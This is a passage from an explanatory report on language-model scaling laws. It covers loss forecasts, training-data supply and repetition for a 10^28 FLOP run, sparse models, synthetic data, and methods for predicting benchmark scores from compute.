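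A moderate break would not change the loss forecast much. If the slope halved at 2×10^25 FLOP, the loss would fall by 0.05 nats by 10^28 FLOP on the original fit, instead of 0.08. The experiments described here showed no clear break in the loss curve, but DeepMind's team saw a slight bend. They got different lines when they fitted the lower, middle and upper thirds of their best runs separately, and the bend suggested that the best model for a very large budget might be smaller than their main estimates.

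### One law for each recipe

The coefficients are also specific to one dataset and training method. DeepMind trained its models on web pages, books, news and code. A different mixture has a different loss floor, and a different way of splitting text into tokens changes the loss per token even if the model is equally good. The forecast of 1.84 nats therefore doesn't predict a 10^28 FLOP model's loss on another developer's test text.

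The best model size may also depend on the data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on code from GitHub and got an exponent a of 0.53, close enough to their main result for them to conclude that the dataset made little difference. The Chinchilla formula in *Scaling Laws for Code* implies 0.38. With ten times the compute, a developer following it would use 2.4 times the parameters and 4.2 times the tokens. The methods and datasets differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat 20 tokens per parameter as a constant. Besiroglu and colleagues cite other work in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower for higher-quality data. In Farseer, the best ratio is higher for large runs because it rises steadily with compute, whereas in the refit in the table it falls slowly to 14.

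Training methods also affect the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a learning-rate schedule more than 25% too long clearly worsened the final loss, and that changing the optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) improved it. A developer planning a 10^28 FLOP run will use methods that none of these public fits cover, probably including a mixture of experts. The Chinchilla and Farseer experiments used only dense models, and Li and colleagues say other designs may have different coefficients.

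DeepMind fitted the Chinchilla formula to models that saw less than one full pass of their training data, so D counts tokens that are new to the model, and the formula has no term for repetition. Its forecasts for 10^28 FLOP hold only if the developer can find at least 155 trillion new tokens of comparable quality, or 480 trillion if the original fit is right.

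## Is there enough data for a 10^28 FLOP run?

A dense model trained with 10^28 FLOP would ideally use between 155 and 480 trillion tokens, depending on which fit of the loss formula is right. A developer could plausibly gather about 200 trillion unique tokens of usable quality, which might be enough for such a model. A mixture of experts, which is the more likely design, would ideally use more, perhaps 630 trillion. Its developer could make up the difference by training on the same data two or three times, using a larger model, or generating text with another model. The first two options seem to have only small drawbacks in experiments, but those experiments used far smaller models.

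### How much data there is

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, though its detailed calculation gives that number in tokens. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty of the estimate, since a word is slightly more than one token on average. The range is from 100 trillion tokens for existing collections, such as the web archive Common Crawl, to 3,000 trillion with private data included.

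Disclosed training sets are much smaller. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on the limits of scaling, gives 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout.

Much of the web is of little use for training. The filtering used to create FineWeb, a public dataset of web pages, removed about 85% of the tokens. Filtering Epoch's 500 trillion tokens as strictly would leave about 75 trillion. Book and newspaper publishers have the means to sue over copyright, which could remove some of the best material, but Epoch expects copyright to have little effect on the total.

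Images, video and audio could add to the supply. Epoch estimates that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Its central guess is 22 tokens for each image or second of video, which gives roughly 400 trillion tokens. Public audio adds another 50 to 100 trillion. But the token count depends heavily on the encoding. One model that Epoch cites uses 1,024 tokens per image, which would multiply the visual total by almost 50 without adding any information. It is also unclear how much a model learns about language from video, because researchers have published little on the question.

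Epoch estimates that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion "effective" tokens will be available in 2030. The upper end represents about 2 quadrillion tokens, each counted ten times because Epoch assumes developers will train on them for ten epochs (passes over the data). Epoch gets the 2 quadrillion by taking high guesses for text and visual data, doubling them for growth by 2030 and removing 80% for quality.

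Two hundred trillion unique tokens is a reasonable middle assumption. A developer would have that many if a fifth of the web's text survived filtering and other media supplied an equal number of tokens. The total would still be five times the size of Llama 4 Scout's dataset.

Waiting for the web to grow won't help much. Epoch expects the stock of web text to grow by 50% by 2030. The compute-optimal number of tokens rises with the square root of compute, so if compute grows 5x a year, the demand for tokens more than doubles every year.

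### Why sparse models want more tokens

A mixture of experts replaces one large block in a layer of the model with many small blocks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Only those experts process the token, so a developer can add experts, and with them parameters, with almost no increase in FLOP per token. At 8x sparsity, the model has eight times as many parameters as it uses on any one token.

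Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, measured the benefit of sparsity with training budgets of 3×10^19 to 10^21 FLOP, leaving between 0% and 98% of the experts inactive. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss, and the best number of active parameters fell as sparsity rose. Each token then takes less compute to process, so the same budget covers more tokens, which the model needs to use its extra capacity. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) confirms at five budgets that both loss and the best number of active parameters fall as sparsity rises. Sparsity still has drawbacks in practice, since extra parameters take up memory and experts on different chips have to exchange data.

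*Slowdown After 2028* uses a chart from Abnar and colleagues' paper to estimate how sparsity changes the best ratio of tokens to active parameters. Compared with a dense model, the ratio is about 3 times higher at 8x sparsity and 6 times higher at about 30x. Meta measured a ratio of 40 tokens per parameter for dense models, for Llama 3 at 4×10^25 FLOP. Multiplying this by the two factors gives 120 tokens per active parameter at 8x sparsity and 240 at about 30x.

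The formula that Abnar and colleagues fitted to their runs gives smaller factors at 10^21 FLOP, about 1.8 at 8x sparsity and 2.1 at 32x, if the active share of the parameters equals the active share of the experts. The formula explained 99% of the variance in the runs used to fit it but only 68% in sparser, held-out models, so it is not a strong reason to reject the chart. Still, a factor of 6 is probably towards the high end, and every run in the study used at most a ten-millionth of 10^28 FLOP.

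### How a developer could cover the shortfall

The token demand follows from the budget C and the ratio r of tokens to active parameters. Since C = 6ND and D = rN, the best number of active parameters is N = √(C/6r). Take a run of 2×10^28 FLOP, which a leading developer might manage for a 2028 model, at 30x sparsity and with 200 trillion unique tokens:

- Active parameters: √(2×10^28 ÷ (6 × 240)) = 3.7 trillion.
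- Tokens wanted: 240 × 3.7 trillion = about 900 trillion.
- Shortfall: 900 ÷ 200 = 4.5x.
- Equal split: √4.5 = 2.1, so the developer makes the model 2.1 times larger and trains on the data 2.1 times.
- Result: 7.9 trillion active parameters, about 240 trillion in total, and 420 trillion tokens seen in training.

The split works because the compute budget fixes the product of parameters and tokens. A model 2.1 times larger can train on 420 trillion tokens instead of 900 trillion, and 2.1 passes over 200 trillion tokens supply that many.

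The same steps for 10^28 FLOP give a milder shortage:

| | Dense | 8x sparsity | 30x sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per active parameter | 40 | 120 | 240 |
| Tokens wanted | 260 trillion | 450 trillion | 630 trillion |
| Shortfall | 1.3x | 2.2x | 3.2x |
| Passes over the data after the split | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Active parameters after the split | 7.3 trillion | 5.6 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
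| Total parameters after the split | 7.3 trillion | 45 trillion | 140 trillion |

These figures depend on the starting ratio. With Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter instead of Llama's 40, the demand falls to 180, 320 and 450 trillion tokens. With Llama's ratio and the smaller factor from Abnar and colleagues' formula, the model with 30x sparsity would need about 370 trillion. The supply of unique tokens matters more than the ratio. At 30x sparsity, a developer with only 40 trillion unique tokens who made up the shortfall partly by repeating data and partly by using a larger model would still need four passes over the data and more than 10 trillion active parameters.

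### What repeated data is worth

The best-known experiments are those of Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They found that up to about four passes over the same data were nearly as good as the same number of fresh tokens, and that the benefit then tailed off. To describe this, they replaced the token count in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number:

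D_eff = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how fast repeated data loses value. *Slowdown After 2028* describes up to 15 repetitions as somewhat useful. If R* is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 passes of fresh data, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16. The 1.8 passes in the table would be worth 1.76, so the loss from repetition would be trivial.

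The weakness of this formula is that it never predicts harm from repeating data. In practice, a model trained too often on the same text begins to memorise it and its loss on new text rises, which is called overfitting. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, point out that Muennighoff's team knew of the problem and removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting the formula.

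Kim and colleagues studied an extreme case, with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. Under the usual training recipe, more passes over the data and more parameters each eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay fixed this, and the loss then fell steadily with model size, towards a limit of 3.43 nats. Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero during training, which discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one.

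Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models did better still. The team estimated that combining this with larger models and strong weight decay could match the usual recipe with 5.17 times less data. That would more than cover the 3.2x shortfall in the table. But the estimate is for the limit of infinitely many, infinitely large models, and Kim and colleagues' largest model had 140 times as many parameters per token as a Chinchilla-optimal model. A developer limited to 10^28 FLOP can't use compute that freely. Stronger weight decay takes no extra compute, so that part of the gain is the most likely to carry over.

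Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, looked at the more relevant case, where both compute and data are limited. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. Their simplest law keeps the Chinchilla formula, counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and adds a penalty for overfitting:

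penalty = P × R × N/U

P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with model size, so a large model should make fewer passes over the same data than a small one. A more flexible version of the law fits better, and Lovelace and colleagues tested it by training the models it predicted would be best. With 500 million unique tokens and 2×10^19 FLOP, it predicted that 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes would be best, while Muennighoff's law predicted 950 million parameters and 7 passes. The larger model's loss was 0.09 nats lower. Strong weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

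These tests also give a rough check on the equal split. In the three cases that Lovelace and colleagues tried, the Chinchilla formula gave 12, 8 and 10 passes. An equal split would reduce those to 3.5, 2.8 and 3.2. The new law gave 5, 5 and 3, so the equal split is roughly right but not precise.

The most recent study, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), supports more repetition. Chai and Xiong trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters with 5 to 300 tokens per parameter and up to 16 epochs. For each run, they also trained a model of the same size on fresh data to measure the value of repetition directly. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four to five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300. When data ran short, the best plan was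 to keep the model near its usual size and cover almost all of the shortfall with repetition, up to about five passes.

At 10^28 FLOP, repeating data to cover the whole 3.2x shortfall would stay under that limit. How compute is split between more passes and a larger model may matter little here, because Chai and Xiong found that moderate errors in the split barely changed the loss. The order of the repeats can matter more. Repeating each portion of the data several times in a row, instead of returning to it once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, which is more than a nat per token. Code also tolerated less repetition than prose.

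All the recommendations depend on the training recipe. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that recommendations based on existing scaling laws are poor because the underlying experiments kept training settings fixed as the models grew.

One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that a web-scale dataset already repeats the same ideas, since it may contain twenty explanations of one equation in different words. Another pass over it would then help less than in small experiments, perhaps much less. The experiments by Muennighoff's team can't rule this out because they used datasets of under a trillion tokens. However, a reply in the same discussion notes that the team found that two passes over the better half of a dataset beat one pass over all of it. A developer can therefore filter strictly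 and repeat what is left, instead of adding poor text to reach 200 trillion tokens.

### Can models write the missing data?

Synthetic data is training data that a model or another program generates. The best argument for it is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A developer can have a model write many solutions to a programming problem, run them all, and keep those that pass the tests. Mathematics allows similar checks. Epoch AI cites AlphaZero, which learned board games entirely by playing against itself, and small language models that matched larger ones after training on carefully made synthetic text. Meta used synthetic data in Llama 3.1 for skills such as using software tools, where good human examples are scarce.

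The compute needed to generate synthetic text wouldn't rule out using it. Suppose the model generating the text had a tenth of the new model's training compute, and therefore about a third of its N parameters. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for training on one. Epoch estimates that letting the generating model reason at length improves its output as much as ten times the training compute would, and takes ten times as much compute per token. Generating a token then takes 10 × 2 × N/3.2, or about 6N operations, the same as training the new model on it. Replacing all the data this way would double the total compute. Replacing only the missing two-thirds of the 630 trillion tokens would add about 70%.

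The main reason to doubt synthetic data is that, when Epoch assessed it in 2024, nobody had publicly shown that it worked for pre-training a frontier model. Models trained too heavily on the output of other models can also degrade, a problem called model collapse. Filtering out bad output is harder for essays or history than for code, which can be tested by running it. Once the checker starts to miss errors, generating and filtering more text stops improving the data. Epoch left synthetic data out of its supply estimates for these reasons, though it expected synthetic data to help. The assessment is two years old, so it may understate what developers can now do.

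A developer short of text could also move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a larger stock of human writing.

### How much wider the loss forecast should be

The two Chinchilla fits predict losses of 1.74 and 1.84 nats at 10^28 FLOP for a dense model trained without repeating any data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) notes that the Chinchilla formula can't represent overfitting.

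By itself, a shortage of tokens would raise the loss only slightly. With 200 trillion unique tokens, the refit predicts no shortage. Under the original fit, a developer could train a larger model on one pass over the data, and the loss would rise by 0.002. With 40 trillion tokens and a single pass, the loss would rise by 0.003 under the refit and 0.015 under the original fit, but the model would need 42 trillion parameters, which would make it very expensive to use.

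The effect of repeating data is harder to estimate. Chai and Xiong found that repetition raises the loss by about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z is the number of extra passes times the number of parameters, divided by the number of unique tokens. For the 30x model in the table, with 1.8 passes and four bytes per token, the loss increase is under 0.001 nats per token if we count only the 4.7 trillion active parameters, and about 0.03 if we count all 140 trillion. Their models were dense, so we can't tell from their experiments which count is right.

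A penalty of 0.03 nats from repeating data was negligible in small models, which had about half a nat of reducible loss. At 10^28 FLOP, the Chinchilla fits leave only 0.03 to 0.05 nats of reducible loss. It is therefore crucial whether the penalty shrinks along with the reducible loss, but Chai and Xiong's largest model had only about 2 billion parameters. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the penalty fell by a fifth to a third as their models grew from 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They attribute this mainly to embeddings making up a smaller share of the parameters in larger models, an effect that would not continue for long.

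Sparsity would also lower the loss, by about 0.01 nats under the formulas, if 30x sparsity were worth six times the compute. A developer could also choose a denser model if smaller runs showed that sparse ones overfit. Allowing for the full 0.03 nats is therefore cautious.

Adding 0.03 nats at the top and taking 0.01 off the bottom widens the forecast from 1.74–1.84 to about 1.73–1.87. The disagreement between the two fits is a larger source of error, but 0.03 nats is still up to half of the improvement they predict over a model of GPT-4's size. The wider range accounts only for the amount of data. A developer who fills the gap with video, synthetic text or lower-quality pages is training on a different mixture, and the Chinchilla fits can't be used to calculate how that changes the loss.

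## How is compute turned into a predicted test score?

Forecasters turn compute into a test score by fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores of existing models and extending it. Some relate the score to compute directly, while others use the loss or scores on other tests as an intermediate step. Forecasts are most accurate for averages over many tasks. One came within a percentage point for a run that used 20 times the compute of the experiments it was based on. On single tests, errors of ten points or more are common. To reach 10^28 FLOP, every method except those that wait until a run has started would have to extrapolate four to eight orders of magnitude beyond its own data, and nobody has published a test of any of these methods over more than about four orders of magnitude.

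### Why the loss is not enough

The Chinchilla fits give a loss of 1.73 to 1.87 nats for a 10^28 FLOP model, with the range widened to allow for a shortage of data. Nobody can tell from the loss whether the model could pass a chemistry exam, because most tokens in a text have little to do with any particular skill. Hu and colleagues point out that two models can have the same average loss but different losses on individual tokens, which may reflect different abilities.

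Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found that the link between a model's loss and its test scores can be weak. They computed the loss of 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on 10 million tokens of web text. They then compared the models' ranking by loss with their rankings on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The rank correlation averaged 0.36, where 1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score and 0 that the two were unrelated. On graduate-level science questions it was 0.25.

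Those models came from six families and had gone through different post-training, which can improve reasoning a great deal without making a model better at predicting web pages. Loss is a much better guide to test scores among models made the same way. A loss forecast is therefore useful only when combined with test scores from models made in roughly the same way.

The size of a fall in loss is also hard to interpret. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) discusses a simple case in which a model must get every token of an answer right. If its average loss on those tokens is L, its chance of getting an ℓ-token answer right is about e^(−ℓL). The Chinchilla fits predict that loss would fall by 0.07 nats between GPT-4's scale and 10^28 FLOP. A fall of that size would about double the chance of a correct ten-token answer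 and make a correct hundred-token answer about 1,100 times as likely.

### A curve from compute straight to the score

The simplest method skips the loss. It assumes that the score follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, in the logarithm of compute:

score = f + (c − f) × σ(a + b × log10 C), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

- f is the floor, the score from guessing.
- c is the ceiling, the highest score any model can reach.
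- a and b come from the fit. They set where the curve rises and how steeply.

A sigmoid makes sense because a score can't stay below the guessing rate for long and can't exceed 100%. It also reduces the problem to fitting a straight line, since the logarithm of (score − f)/(c − score) equals a + b × log10 C, where f is the curve's floor, c is its ceiling and C is training compute.

Owen (2024) used curves of this kind to extrapolate benchmark scores from compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), later tested them as a baseline for their own method. They fitted the curves to models trained with at most 8.4×10^22 FLOP, the compute of the smallest Llama 2 model, and predicted the scores of models trained with more. They used four tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, that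 earlier researchers had singled out because scores on them seemed to jump suddenly with scale. The typical error (the root mean square) was 11 to 35 percentage points, depending on the task. Ruan and colleagues think the errors were probably this large because they pooled models from many developers, who get very different results from the same amount of compute.

To see how a sigmoid forecast works and how much it depends on its inputs, suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 45% on a four-choice test and one trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 60%. Guessing gives 25%, and the ceiling is 100%.

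- The first model has covered 20/75 = 0.267 of the distance from floor to ceiling, and the second 35/75 = 0.467.
- The log-odds of these shares are ln(0.267/0.733) = −1.01 and ln(0.467/0.533) = −0.13, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.88.
- Three more tenfold increases give −0.13 + 3 × 0.88 = 2.5.
- σ(2.5) is 0.924, so the predicted score at 10^28 FLOP is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.924 = 94%.

A straight line through the same two scores would give 105%, which is impossible. The next table shows the same calculation with small changes to the assumptions.

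| | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, ceiling 100% | 45% | 60% | 76% | 88% | 94% |
| Second score 57% | 45% | 57% | 70% | 82% | 90% |
| Ceiling 90% | 45% | 60% | 74% | 83% | 87% |
| Both changes | 45% | 57% | 69% | 78% | 84% |

Lowering the second score by three points reduces the forecast by only four points, but it raises the predicted error rate by about two-thirds, from 6% to 10%. A three-point difference could easily be due to chance, since a score of 60% on a 200-question test has a standard error of about 3.5 points from the choice of questions alone.

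The ceiling is harder to see in the data. If a tenth of the questions have wrong answer keys or no clear answer, even a perfect model would score about 90%, and the forecast drops to 87%. At 10^26 FLOP, the curves with and without flawed questions differ by only two points, so results at that scale would barely distinguish them.

All four forecasts also put the 10^28 FLOP model near the maximum score, where the score no longer tells us much about what the model can do. A harder test would be more informative, but if all the existing models score close to guessing on it, there is no slope to extrapolate.

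### Going through the loss

The two-step method first predicts the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. This lets a forecaster use cheap, smooth loss measurements for most of the extrapolation. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three public web datasets, and used these formulas:

- L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)
- Error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

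M is the number of training tokens per parameter, and E is the irreducible loss, as in the Chinchilla formula. The other letters are fitted constants. Changing M shifts the loss curve up or down without changing the exponent on compute, which is convenient because many developers deliberately train models smaller than the compute-optimal size.

The loss step needed only five small models, trained with 2.4×10^19 FLOP in total. The second step needed a sixth model, with 1.4 billion parameters, which brought the total to 2.7×10^20 FLOP. Gadre and colleagues then predicted the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with over 20 times as much compute as all six combined. The table shows the relative error in the predicted error rate, so predicting a 33% error rate when the actual rate is 30% would count as a 10% error.

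| Test | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28.96% | 5.21% | 26.06% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15.01% | 14.39% | 16.55% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 16.80% | 8.44% | 1.92% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 79.58% | 25.73% | 81.96% |

The longest extrapolation was to a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, which used about 7.6×10^21 FLOP. The forecast of that model's average across 17 tasks was off by 3.6%.

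The averages are impressive, but the 0.05% error is partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left the sixth model out of the second fit, the same forecast was off by 10.64%. They also chose tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored ten points above guessing. That excluded MMLU and other tests too hard for the small models, though they report that adding such tests doesn't invalidate their results. The models had no post-training, and a forecast works only for models trained on the same data as those in the fit.

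Meta used a different version of the two-step method to forecast its flagship model, as it describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Instead of the loss on general text, it measured the loss on the correct answers to the test's own questions, which is more closely tied to the score. The steps were:

- Train models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using 6×10^18 to 10^22 FLOP each.
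- Fit a straight line from compute to the loss on correct answers, and extend it to 3.8×10^25 FLOP.
- Fit a sigmoid from that loss to accuracy, using the same small models and the older Llama 2 models.
- Read off the accuracy at the predicted loss.

The forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, was only slightly too low. Meta describes this as an extrapolation over four orders of magnitude. The flagship used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small models, a difference of 3.6 orders of magnitude.

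But only the step from compute to loss extrapolated that far. The step from loss to accuracy included data from Llama 2 models, the largest of which used about 8×10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/45 of the flagship's compute. Meta shows a single test and gives no figure for the error. Like OpenAI with its GPT-4 forecasts, Meta was reporting on its own success.

Hu and colleagues measured the error from the second step alone by giving sigmoid fits the true loss of each model. Over 66 tasks, the predicted accuracy was still off by 3.56 percentage points on average. On MMLU the average error was 3.6 points, barely better than the 3.9 points from ignoring the loss and always predicting the average accuracy of the models in the fit. These were fairly small models, many of which score close to chance on MMLU, so there was little variation in accuracy to predict from the loss.

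Uncertainty about the irreducible loss E would also make the two-step method's predictions less certain at 10^28 FLOP. In Gadre and colleagues' formula, the lowest possible error rate is ε − k × e^(−γE), so the best possible score depends on E. The two Chinchilla fits give values of E that differ by 0.12 nats. The formula also allows the minimum error rate to be negative, so a fit that works well for small models could predict an impossible score for a very large one.

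### Using other test scores as the yardstick

Ruan and colleagues wanted to use the hundreds of public models without assuming that every developer gets the same capability from a given amount of compute. Their method, called observational scaling, replaces compute with a few measures of general capability taken from the models' scores on standard tests.

They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, truthfulness and programming. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One such sum explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. The largest is close to a general average, while the other two emphasise reasoning and programming. The forecast then has two parts:

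- S = θ × log C + ν, where S is the list of capability measures and each model family has its own θ and ν.
- score = σ(β × S + α), where α and β are the same for all families.

Within a model family, general capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the slopes differed widely between families. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.52 to general capability in the Llama 2 family and only 0.13 in OPT, an older family from the same company. This is why a single curve from compute to score works badly when it covers many developers.

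On the four BIG-bench tasks, using capability instead of compute cut the errors considerably:

| Task | Typical error using compute | Typical error using capability |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well models would do as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. They used weaker models to forecast the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on the AgentBench test, with a typical error of 1.5 points. Their forecast for GPT-4 on another test, AgentBoard, was off by 6 points. In May 2024 they published their formulas and promised to check them against new models four months later. They checked 20 models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and judged the predictions for the BIG-bench tasks accurate.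 Predictions published in advance are stronger evidence than tests on models that were already known, because the method can't be adjusted to fit the answers.

These tests started from the larger model's actual scores on the eight standard tests, which nobody has for a 10^28 FLOP model. A forecaster would have to predict that model's general capability from compute, using the slope of a model family that doesn't exist yet. From 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP, the Llama 2 slope adds 1.56 to predicted general capability and the OPT slope adds 0.39.

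The straight line can't continue that far. The weights in the general measure sum to 2.6, so a model with perfect marks on all eight tests would score 2.6, but the Llama 2 line reaches 2.7 at 10^28 FLOP. The forecaster would need harder tests and a new fit long before that point. Ruan and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to study post-training and prompting techniques, for which the model's standard scores are usually available.

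### The best score at a given compute

Average trends are less useful to a developer who expects to match its best competitors. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the top of the range of scores at a given amount of pre-training compute. It uses about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and over 2,000 more tested for the paper, nearly all of them post-trained. For each test, it fits a sigmoid curve of score against compute that 98% of the models should fall below.

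The fitting rule penalises a model above the curve 49 times as much as one the same distance below it, so the curve runs near the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues avoided using the single best score because it can be an accident. For example, one model built on a one-billion-parameter base scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best model on the same base scored 36%. The higher score could be due to test questions in that model's training data.

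For a base model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the curves give these scores:

| Test | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 82.8% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 53.9% |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% |

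The paper describes this as performance a developer can expect with high probability. This holds only for a developer whose methods match the best in the sample, since 98% of the models did worse.

To test whether the curves hold for later models, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted curves to each of the first three, and checked each against the next period. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two points of the intended 98%. Averaged over all six tests, the sigmoid was off by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so a small error on this measure is not very hard to achieve. The models they tested themselves, released up to March 2026, also mostly scored below the earlier curves.

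Mathematics was the exception. In a separate fit by model size and date, the attainable score on MATH Level 5 for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. A budget of 10^24 FLOP is enough to train such a model on about 13 trillion tokens, so the 53.9% in the table is already far too low. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, the attainable score in the same fit rose from 15% to 52%. The method counts only pre-training compute, but post-training also improved scores, most of all on mathematics and following instructions.

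Zhang and colleagues also fitted curves to leading commercial models for which compute estimates exist. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the science questions, rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 showed no pattern.

These results concern change over time at a fixed amount of compute. Zhang and colleagues tested each curve only where the older and newer models overlapped in compute, to avoid extrapolating. They did not test extending the curves from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP, and the resulting forecast would depend heavily on where each sigmoid levels off.

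### Letting a neural network make the forecast

A forecaster can also train a model to predict scores instead of choosing a formula. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), an early attempt, trained predictors on BIG-bench results. These predictors did best when the training data contained a similar model family or a similar task, which is a drawback when forecasting a model unlike any before it.

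Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network on 9,504 accuracy curves from open models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network predicts a model's accuracy over the last 80% of its training run from its accuracy over the first 20% and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 tokens of text. Its average error over the 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the sigmoid fits. It was also more accurate than the sigmoid fits on models with up to 12 billion parameters and on 13 tasks it had not been trained on.

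The network also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80% intervals were only slightly too narrow, containing the true accuracy 77.6% of the time. But Hu and colleagues estimate that about 90% of its gain over sigmoids comes from data on how accuracy developed earlier in the same run, and the rest from the token probabilities. In a 10^28 FLOP run that lasts 145 days, the first forecast would arrive after 29 days, when the developer would already have used 2×10^27 FLOP.

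Patel and colleagues get information from tasks that a model can't yet do. They feed the model an expert's written solution and record how well it predicts each token, for instance how often the expert's choice is among the model's top five predictions. A model that fails a problem may still recognise the right next step when it sees the steps before it. Combinations of these statistics ranked the 18 reasoning models with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the loss on web text. Patel and colleagues also used the statistics early in a training run to predict accuracy after 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of the alternatives.

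However, a ranking shows only which of several models is likely to be best, and the method can't be used without the model itself. Before a 10^28 FLOP run starts, a developer could apply the method only to smaller models and would still have to extrapolate from them.

### How far each method has been tested

The table below compares, in orders of magnitude of compute, the distance over which researchers have tested each method with the distance from its data to 10^28 FLOP.

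| Method | Largest run in the fit (FLOP) | Largest run in the test (FLOP) | Distance tested | Distance to 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sigmoid and observational scaling, Ruan and colleagues | 8.4×10^22 | 3.8×10^25 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Two-step method, Gadre and colleagues | 2.4×10^20 | 7.6×10^21 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| Compute to loss, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 10^22 | 3.8×10^25 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Loss to accuracy, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 8×10^23 | 3.8×10^25 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
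| Prescriptive scaling, Zhang and colleagues | 10^24 (published table) | same range as the fit | 0 | 4.0 |
| Neural network, Hu and colleagues | first 20% of a run | the full run | 0.7 | 0.7, once the run has begun |
| Expert solutions, Patel and colleagues | first 1/18 of a run | the full run | 1.3 | 1.3, once the run has begun |

For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues used a lower limit of about 2×10^22 FLOP, which stretches the distance tested to 3.3.

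New data would shorten the distances in the last column. 10^28 FLOP is 2.4 orders of magnitude away from Llama 3.1 405B, roughly as far as Ruan and colleagues extrapolated in their longest tests. A developer with its own results at 10^27 FLOP would be only one order of magnitude away, which is less than Gadre and colleagues covered when they predicted an average over 17 tasks. It would still need to keep its training recipe much the same and use a test that its current model neither fails nor nearly completes.

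The larger run would also help the developer estimate the ceiling. In the worked example, the curves with and without flawed questions are two points apart at 10^26 FLOP and five points apart at 10^27. On a 200-question test, five points is about two standard errors, so the developer would have a fair idea which curve was right but could not be sure.

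## Why are individual abilities harder to predict than averages?

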